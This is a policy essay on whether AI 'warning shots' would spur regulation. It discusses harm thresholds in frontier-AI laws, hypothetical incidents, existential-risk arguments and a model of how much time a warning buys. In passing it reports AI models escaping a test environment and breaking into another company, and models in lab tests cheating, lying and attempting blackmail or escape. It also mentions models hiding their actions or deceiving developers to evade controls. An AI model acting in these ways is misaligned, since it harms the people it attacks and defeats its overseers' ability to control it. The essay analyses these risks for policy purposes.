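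The security experts who expected a "Three Mile Island for AI" are at the low end of the estimates. Some AI safety researchers have similarly thought that catching a model copying itself out of its developer's computers would be enough, since there would be no innocent explanation. The Hugging Face breach came fairly close to this. Muncaster reported in *Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026) that OpenAI itself called the breach a warning to the world, and Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that many others had used the same phrase.

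When an event hurts nobody, people are free to interpret it as they like, and many drew a different lesson from the breach. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that industry critics blamed many of the year's incidents on the companies' own security lapses. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. When Senator Paul blocked the kill switch bill in September, Bolt (2026) congratulated him in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

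Others think only a major disaster would shift the balance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because "that would get governments to regulate." Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* adds that the executive did not expect governments to step in without one. This is a second-hand remark by one unnamed person. Chernobyl is also a poor precedent for it, because the treaties that followed left each country in charge of its own reactors.

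Even a disaster might not persuade the sceptics. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people who doubted that AI was a serious threat said that a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.10 per cent to only 0.25 per cent. But a law can pass without sceptics changing their minds. Most of the Republicans who stopped blocking bank reform in 2010 still voted against it.

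### The harm thresholds in AI laws

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 already set out how much harm makes an AI incident catastrophic, and they share a definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

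The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its threshold determines which dangers developers must plan for, not when a legislature should act, but it is a useful comparison because several of the most influential disasters, including Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez, had death tolls below it. The House's kill switch bill sets much lower thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million.

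*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rules like these detect the incidents they should. It develops eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination and two for an alert to other countries. The other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, did not qualify for any international response.

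Under these criteria, three kinds of incident would trigger an immediate response even if nobody had yet been harmed: a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer losing control of a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

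SB 53 defines a reportable incident more narrowly. A developer must report stolen weights only if death, injury or property damage results, although the developer may be unable to find out what the thieves do with them. The European Union's AI Act also requires actual harm in nearly all cases. Gomez and colleagues found one clear exception to this requirement in SB 53, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

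Gradual harm may never cross a threshold. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these problems, but if it worsened even a small share of them, the total harm would be large, though no single conversation would count as a catastrophe. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, and no single image would have counted as a catastrophe either.

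EU rules partly solve this by requiring financial firms to add together computer failures with the same cause. Gomez and colleagues also recommend copying how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses rise above a set level. AI developers could likewise report when a known harm becomes unusually common, though they would first have to agree on how to define it.

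Loss of control may be gradual too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) describes a five-level severity scale intended to help policymakers decide when to intervene. At level 3 people can still correct the problem, but at level 4 they may be losing that ability, perhaps because the model is hiding what it does. Such a scale could help officials who are already watching, but it is less likely to rouse voters, who tend to notice accidents and deaths rather than a change in a score. If a few families had not sued, chatbots' effects on teenagers might have attracted as little notice as the slow harm from tranquillisers.

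### Three hypothetical incidents

Suppose one of the following incidents happened in the United States in 2027. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows are guesses based on the earlier cases.

| | Power failure | Disease outbreak | Costly breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An AI agent cuts power to several states for four days, and 60 people die | A small group spreads a disease with a chatbot's help, and 2,000 people die | AI agents steal $5 billion from banks, and nobody is hurt |
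| Visible victims | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Whom people would blame | The developer, the power company or a foreign government | The attackers first, then the developer if records survive | The banks and the developer |
| Closest ready bill | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act or MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
| Likely split in industry | Power companies against AI developers | Closed developers against open ones | Banks against AI developers |
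| What developers would probably keep | Freedom to release models without approval | Freedom to keep training new models | Freedom from binding safety standards |

Booth observed that the behaviour seen in July could have been much worse inside a hospital or power grid. If a developer's own model escaped from a test and caused a power failure, the case would resemble an oil spill, with one obvious company to blame. The AI Kill Switch Act would be the natural response, because it is short, has sponsors from both parties and is easy to explain. Complying with it would also be fairly cheap for developers. Anthropic switched off two of its models for every user in June, so it could already do much of what the bill requires.

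Even with the same number of deaths, the bill would do less if foreign hackers had been running an open model on their own computers, since no American company could switch it off. Politicians would blame the foreign government, and perhaps the power company for its poor security. Congress might respond with sanctions and new rules for power companies, but none for AI developers.

**The outbreak** would do the most harm of the three and could also be the hardest to trace. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and people still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory. AI Impacts found that suspicion of a laboratory origin led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy. The World Health Organization's members agreed on a pandemic treaty in 2025, after more than three years of talks, but it has no direct means of enforcement and the United States is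 not a party.

A chatbot's records could settle whether it helped the attackers. There might be a transcript of them asking for help and getting it, much as there was a transcript of Adam Raine's conversations. Such a transcript would be a strong argument for making developers prove that a model is safe before they release it, as drug firms have had to do since 1938. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act already contain versions of this rule. If the attackers had used an open model on their own computer, there might be no record. Closed developers could then support restrictions on open models, which would also hurt their competitors.

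People can also blame a technology that had little to do with the harm. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed, among the events that came before a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified food. After a disease outbreak, many people might blame AI even if no chatbot had given useful advice.

Of the three incidents, the public would most easily forget a breach that let attackers steal $5 billion from banks, but its victims would be unusually powerful. Banks are few, rich and well organised, and their regulators already feared AI-powered attacks. In Olson's terms, one concentrated industry would be demanding protection from another. That may produce a law more reliably than waiting for a diffuse public to become angry, though the banks would also want to avoid liability for their own security failures.

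The FRONTIER Act fits this incident best. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, announced the bill, which has three sponsors from each party, on 23 July, the same day as the House's kill switch bill. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), developers would have to report critical safety incidents, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The government would license outside organisations to check developers' work, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced.

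Developers might demand that federal rules preempt state laws in return for accepting them. According to Roll Call (2026), an earlier draft bill would have overridden for three years state laws on AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the federal requirements were milder than the state ones, the industry could emerge from a scandal with weaker rules than it faced before.

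Lawsuits would probably move faster than Congress if company documents showed that managers had known of the danger. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that the New York Times report on OpenAI's internal warnings would be "Exhibit One" in any suit, and compared the case to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a fuel tank prone to catch fire. Plaintiffs would still need to prove a loss, which the banks could easily do.

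Of the three incidents, only the outbreak seems likely to lead to a requirement that models be approved before release, and only if there is good evidence that a particular model contributed. The other two would more probably lead to reporting duties, audits and emergency powers. In each case, changing who was to blame could affect the resulting law more than doubling the number of deaths would.

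The date of the incident would matter as well. The Congress that begins in January 2027 will have nearly two years to pass a bill, far longer than its predecessor had after the July breach. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, but they can reuse the existing drafts. AI legislation also has some support in both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

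### Incidents that speed AI up

A shock can also persuade a government to develop a technology faster. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but Americans feared that the same rockets could carry nuclear warheads. Within a year, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into American schools and universities. By 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, was three times its level before the launch.

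Here too, the proposal came before the crisis. The engineer Vannevar Bush had recommended a first budget of $33.5 million for the National Science Foundation, but it got only $3.5 million in its first full year. Sputnik gave people who wanted more research a political opportunity, as thalidomide later did for Kefauver.

If a Chinese model broke into American power stations, many politicians would probably treat it as another Sputnik, and developers would argue that any limit on their models helped China. The same attack by an escaped American model would strengthen the case for restrictions. But the July breach involved American models, and it still led Clem Delangue of Hugging Face to ask for fewer limits on the models that defenders use.

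Congress could also restrict and accelerate AI in the same law, by requiring safety tests while spending billions on AI for the armed forces and cyber defence. Supporters of a slowdown would then have to explain how it would apply to Chinese developers, since an American law alone cannot bind them.

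## Whether catastrophic risks leave room to learn

Every disaster so far has left many people alive to respond. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and could have amended it later if it had worked badly. Some AI researchers fear an accident that would leave nobody alive to respond. If they are right, people will have to learn from a milder event and finish responding to it before that accident happens.

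### When the first error is final

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, separates disasters from which humanity could recover from those it could not. He calls a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The world wars, the Black Death and Chernobyl fell far short of this. His list of possible causes includes nuclear war, engineered viruses and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) whose makers have given it the wrong goals.

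People learned to manage epidemics and car crashes largely by trial and error. They saw what went wrong, limited the damage and changed their habits or laws. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for an existential risk, because the first error leaves nobody able to learn from it. Governments would have to foresee a kind of disaster that has never happened and pay to prevent it. Toby Ord, another philosopher, makes much the same argument in *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom adds that protection against existential risk is a global public good. A country that pays for it gets only part of the benefit, so governments are tempted to leave the work to others, as Olson argued individuals are.

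The argument shows only that nobody can learn from the catastrophe itself. Smaller accidents might still teach people enough to avoid it. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a huge one, though Bostrom thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. Theory can sometimes replace experience. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they could calculate whether it would. But nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

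An essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, argues that people are not powerful enough to build a weapon that could kill everyone, but are capable of recovering from their own mistakes. That has been true of every technology so far, but Bostrom's argument requires only a serious chance that it won't be true of a future one.

### Why governments neglect rare disasters

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) describes how people mismanage a catastrophe because it is too rare for anyone to have experience of it. He contrasts this with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking a little more. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that kind of tragedy.

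Wiener gives three main reasons. The first is what he calls the "unavailability heuristic". People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they underrate kinds of disaster that have never happened. The second is "mass numbing", in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The third is "underdeterrence". The threat of a lawsuit or fine does little to deter a company if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway or destroy the courts.

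These problems would weaken several things that helped the public in earlier cases. Before a catastrophe happens, there are no victims whose families could show legislators a photograph, as Adam Raine's parents could. State attorneys general won billions of dollars from Meta while Congress was deadlocked, but no company could pay damages for hundreds of millions of deaths.

Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for governments to act early than uncertainty, the reason that people who favour precaution often give. If a new product's effects are limited, a careful trial can resolve uncertainty about them with tolerable harm, and drug firms have tested medicines this way since 1962. The case for acting early is much stronger when the trial itself could cause a catastrophe.

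He also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about dangers that people have lived through. AI fits this only partly, since a majority of Americans in a September 2026 poll already saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. But saying so in a poll takes little effort, and it doesn't mean that many of them will base their vote on the issue.

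Wiener thinks precaution can go too far. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture he gave there, notes his warning that a measure against one catastrophe may make another more likely. Strict limits on AI, for instance, might delay tools that would help contain a pandemic.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought governments were already trying too hard to prevent accidents, and the Three Mile Island accident did not change his mind. Four days after it began, he explained why in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist (Wildavsky, 1979). He argued that if nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, nobody can do anything new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve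 later ones by learning how the early ones fail. Proving that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because someone can always think of another way for things to go wrong.

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation (preventing harm) from resilience (being able to recover from it). He feared that spending heavily on anticipation would use up the resources needed for resilience. Safety measures can also interfere with each other, as Wildavsky and Nichols found with nuclear reactors in *Nuclear Power Regulation*. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when the safeguards in leading American models stopped its staff from using those models to analyse the attack.

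He made an exception for the worst dangers. His letter recommends guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they arise. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Sanford Weiner (1978) wrote that people need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky likewise accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

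Wildavsky and Bostrom agree on the principle, but they would probably disagree about AI. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review by the sociologist James Short (1990), Wildavsky's book favours anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. Nobody can predict an AI catastrophe with confidence, and researchers disagree about how to prevent one. By Wildavsky's test, society should therefore rely on resilience to such a catastrophe, but Bostrom thinks that resilience is impossible.

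The test seems to fail here because it assumes that society survives when one of its parts fails. Wildavsky argued that a society stays stable by letting its parts take risks, much as an economy adapts when firms go bankrupt. Short points out that backups work only if they don't all fail together, and that complex, tightly connected systems are prone to such failures. If one developer's mistake destroyed everything, no society would be left to adapt.

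Most AI harms leave room to learn. Companies and legislatures can adapt after a data breach, a flattering chatbot or a wave of deepfakes, so Wildavsky's advice suits those cases well. A rule that treated every chatbot as a possible catastrophe would repeat the error he criticized. But it is hard to decide which experiments could have irreversible effects, because someone has to decide before seeing the results.

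### How much time a warning buys

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the speed of a response affects the odds of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose warnings arrive at an average rate of w a year and catastrophes at c a year, and an effective response takes L years from the first warning. The response comes in time if no catastrophe occurs before the first warning or in the L years after it.

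The chance that a warning comes first is w/(w + c). If warnings are ten times as frequent as catastrophes, for example, the odds are ten to one. The chance of getting through L years without a catastrophe is e^(−cL), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the response is in time:

w/(w + c) × e^(−cL)

Suppose a warning comes every two years on average (w = 0.5) and a response takes four years. If a catastrophe comes once in 20 years on average (c = 0.05), the chance of completing the response before a catastrophe is 0.91 × 0.82, or about 74 per cent. If a catastrophe comes once in five years (c = 0.2), the chance is 0.71 × 0.45, or about 32 per cent. In the second case, there is a 29 per cent chance that the catastrophe comes before any warning, and a 39 per cent chance that it comes after a warning but before the response is complete.

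The table keeps w at 0.5 and takes most of its response times from past cases.

| Response time | Where it comes from | Chance if c = 0.05 | Chance if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Drug law after thalidomide | 90% | 68% |
| 17 months | Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez | 85% | 54% |
| 4 years | The example above | 74% | 32% |
| 15 years | Tobacco law after the leaked papers | 43% | 4% |
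| 21 years | Retirement of most single-hull tankers after the Exxon Valdez | 32% | 1% |

The Exxon Valdez appears twice because a danger can remain after a law is passed to address it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions likewise have an 18-month delay.

When catastrophe is fairly likely, a faster response helps more than extra warnings. With c = 0.2 and a four-year response, doubling the rate of warnings raises the chance of success from 32 to 37 per cent. Even an immediate warning would raise it only to 45 per cent, while halving the response time to two years would raise it to 48 per cent.

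Both rates are constant in the model, which is doubtful for a technology that keeps getting more capable. If c rose from 0.05 before the warning to 0.2 after it, the chance would fall from 74 to 41 per cent. If the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026 continues, the years after a warning could well be more dangerous than those before it.

It also assumes that warnings and catastrophes are independent. The same careless practices probably cause both, so a large accident may be more likely in a year with many small ones. That link would help in one way, because warnings would tend to come when people most need them.

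The model's most important assumption is that the response to a warning works. If only one warning in five led to an effective response and the others changed nothing, useful warnings would arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the chances in the four-year example would fall to 55 and 15 per cent. But the model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out anything that developers and governments do without a warning.

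Much of the disagreement about whether to wait for evidence is about the value of c, which nobody knows. Sceptics about AI catastrophe think it is close to zero. If it were 0.001, the chance of responding in time would be over 99 per cent, and waiting would be quite safe.

### What governments learned from COVID-19

COVID-19 killed millions of people, so it is a good test of whether governments learn from a very large disaster. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) found that the pandemic poorly fitted the standard definition of a focusing event, which one of them, Thomas Birkland, had written. It fitted poorly because the disease spread over weeks, struck the whole world and was familiar to officials before most of the public had heard of it.

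COVID-19 dominated American politics all the same. Congress passed eleven laws on it between March and August 2020, one of them two days after its introduction. The laws paid for testing, sick leave, loans to small businesses and much else, and the largest cost $2 trillion. None was designed to prevent the next pandemic. But DeLeo and colleagues found some learning by trial and error. When small businesses complained about the rules of a loan programme, Congress changed them within about three months.

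The study ended in autumn 2020, too early to expect many preventive measures, but some came later. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. In 2024 the World Health Organization's members amended their binding health regulations to add a "pandemic emergency" alert, and the next year they agreed on the pandemic treaty. But the United States rejected the amendments and stayed out of the treaty. Even if the treaty counts as an effective response, it came more than five years after the first cases.

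Scientists responded far better than legislators did. Manufacturers had vaccines within a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published, largely because researchers had been working on the technology for years. This is the kind of resilience Wildavsky recommended. It probably saved millions of lives, but it depended on most people surviving until the vaccines arrived.

The oversight of risky research changed much less. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly to study it. Soares and Yudkowsky (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider the pandemic a wasted warning about this research. They argue that even a remote chance that it had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists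 conduct. In August 2025 the research was still largely unrestricted around the world, and the subject had become more partisan. The United States was moving to end public funding for it, but there was little international coordination.

Many virologists would dispute the view that the research has had negligible benefits, but the lack of an agreed cause for the pandemic probably matters more. People can learn by trial and error only if they know what the error was. Nobody has proved where the COVID-19 virus came from, so people who thought the research was safe before the pandemic could go on thinking so.

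### Should anyone count on AI warnings?

Soares and Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that AI warnings would do much better. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so early signs of danger will tend to look minor and people will get used to them. By 2025 researchers had seen models cheat on programming tasks, lie, and attempt blackmail or escape in laboratory tests. This drew little reaction, partly because the behaviour was rare and the tests were contrived, although people used to say it would make the whole world take notice.

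They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a survivable disaster. They think a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop, so any warning would come from a much less capable system. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, developers could respond that the world urgently needed better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the chatbot, developers could say that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

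Engineers might not know what to fix after an AI disaster, either. A fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal in January 1967. NASA understood every component of the spacecraft, and traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky coolant pipe. It went on to land astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer can't trace the behaviour to a specific fault, and instead retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

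The Hugging Face breach supports only some of this. Legislators, employees and chief executives reacted strongly to it, although it injured nobody. But some people concluded that defenders needed less restricted AI, and the companies remained free to train more capable models. The engineering argument doesn't hold for part of what went wrong, because a test environment with a route to the internet is an ordinary security fault that engineers can find and fix. It is much harder to explain why the models broke into another company, and to be sure that a later model won't.

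Some campaigners for a pause in AI development consider it callous to hope for a warning that kills even a few people, because they are trying to prevent deaths. They also worry that people who expect a disaster to persuade the public will put off doing so themselves, and that an unprepared public will not understand what it has seen. The partisan split over the collapse of FTX gives this last worry some support. But people can prepare for an accident without wanting one, and a good bill would be useful even if no accident happened.

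Others think useful warnings are more likely than Soares and Yudkowsky believe. Today's models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a dangerous one might overestimate its abilities and fail publicly. Developers also replace their models often, so a model with bad goals might act before it was ready. On this view, governments can learn from a series of small incidents. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem rather than a single event. The run of tanker accidents in 1989 and 1990 fits that finding, as does the July breach, which followed the alarm over Mythos.

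But repeated small accidents can make people complacent. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes a 1962 study of people who lived on flood plains, who seemed not to worry about losses larger than those they had recently experienced. If AI agents break into a company every few months and nobody dies, legislators may prepare only for more break-ins.

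The two sides disagree mainly about whether a failed attempt by a dangerous AI is likely to come before a successful one. The incidents so far cannot settle this, because both sides would expect small, survivable accidents first.

Another, more hopeful argument is that AI regulation doesn't need a disaster first, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill politicians too. Presidents and legislators were unlikely to take thalidomide or live beside an oil spill, so waiting to regulate put them at little personal risk. Self-preservation may well make them more attentive to AI, but it didn't stop the superpowers from building huge nuclear arsenals, even though, as Bostrom observes, people had predicted the arms race.

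### Learning without a disaster

Near-miss reporting gives people some of the information a disaster would. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but TWA's pilots had not heard about it. The United States later set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which cannot punish pilots.

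A similar system for AI could collect reports of escapes that developers stopped in time and safeguards that almost failed. California's SB 53 would miss many of these because it mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. Keeping the reports confidential would encourage companies to file them, especially if they feared lawsuits, but it would hide them from voters. Near-miss reporting is therefore better at improving safety under existing rules than at overcoming industry opposition to new ones.

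Demonstrations can persuade people who would ignore a written report. Mythos, for example, alarmed intelligence chiefs before anyone had used it in a major attack. Demonstrations work less well on sceptics, who can call them contrived. They also carry risks. The Hugging Face breach, for instance, began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack.

Analysts can also work from imagined disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter, warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios, and combine this with numerical estimates of the risk. Wildavsky would have objected that possible evils are endless, and an agency that planned for all of them would do nothing else. Scenarios are most useful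 when they reveal a missing power or piece of equipment, particularly if several reveal the same gap.

Near-miss reports, demonstrations and scenarios all provide warnings. Bills drafted in advance shorten the response. In the comparison of twelve cases, every law that passed quickly had at least an early draft beforehand. Executive actions can be drafted in advance too. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) contains text for an executive order that would require agencies to report on catastrophic risks, and for an amendment to the government's guidance on policy analysis. A president could issue such an order without waiting for Congress.

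Speaker Johnson complained that technical progress had made a House report obsolete. Bills drafted early will also date quickly if they name particular tests or amounts of computing. Rules on who may inspect a model, who may stop its release and how a company can appeal should last longer. The FDA has kept its power to refuse a drug through several generations of laboratory methods.

**Pre-agreed triggers** could save even more time. A legislature would decide now that certain restrictions begin automatically if a specified event occurs, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control. Suppose the four-year response in the model consists of three years to pass a law and one year to implement it. A trigger that removed the first three years would raise the chance of success from 32 to 58 per cent when c is 0.2.

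Triggers can fail if nobody is required to act on them, as happened for sixteen years with the Oil Pollution Act's inflation adjustments. A trigger for AI would need an independent body to decide whether the event had happened, and outsiders would need the right to sue if the government failed to act. Otherwise a developer could argue about the definition until public attention faded, or avoid running the test that would reveal the problem.

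Legislators would also have to agree on the trigger in advance, when voters are paying less attention and lobbying works best. Companies may resist a restriction that depends on a future event less than an immediate one, since many of their managers will think the event unlikely. But they might also accept the trigger and then push for a threshold so high that only a catastrophe would reach it. The House's kill switch bill avoids part of this problem, because a model's attempt to evade shutdown could justify an order even if nobody had died.

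A rule that developers need approval before they train or use a model doesn't depend on a trigger or a warning, because it forbids the dangerous step by default. It is also the option closest to what Wildavsky called trial without error. Peltzman's estimate of the drugs lost after 1962 suggests how much such a rule can hold back new products. Losses like that would be much harder to justify for ordinary chatbots than for the few models that might do irreversible harm.
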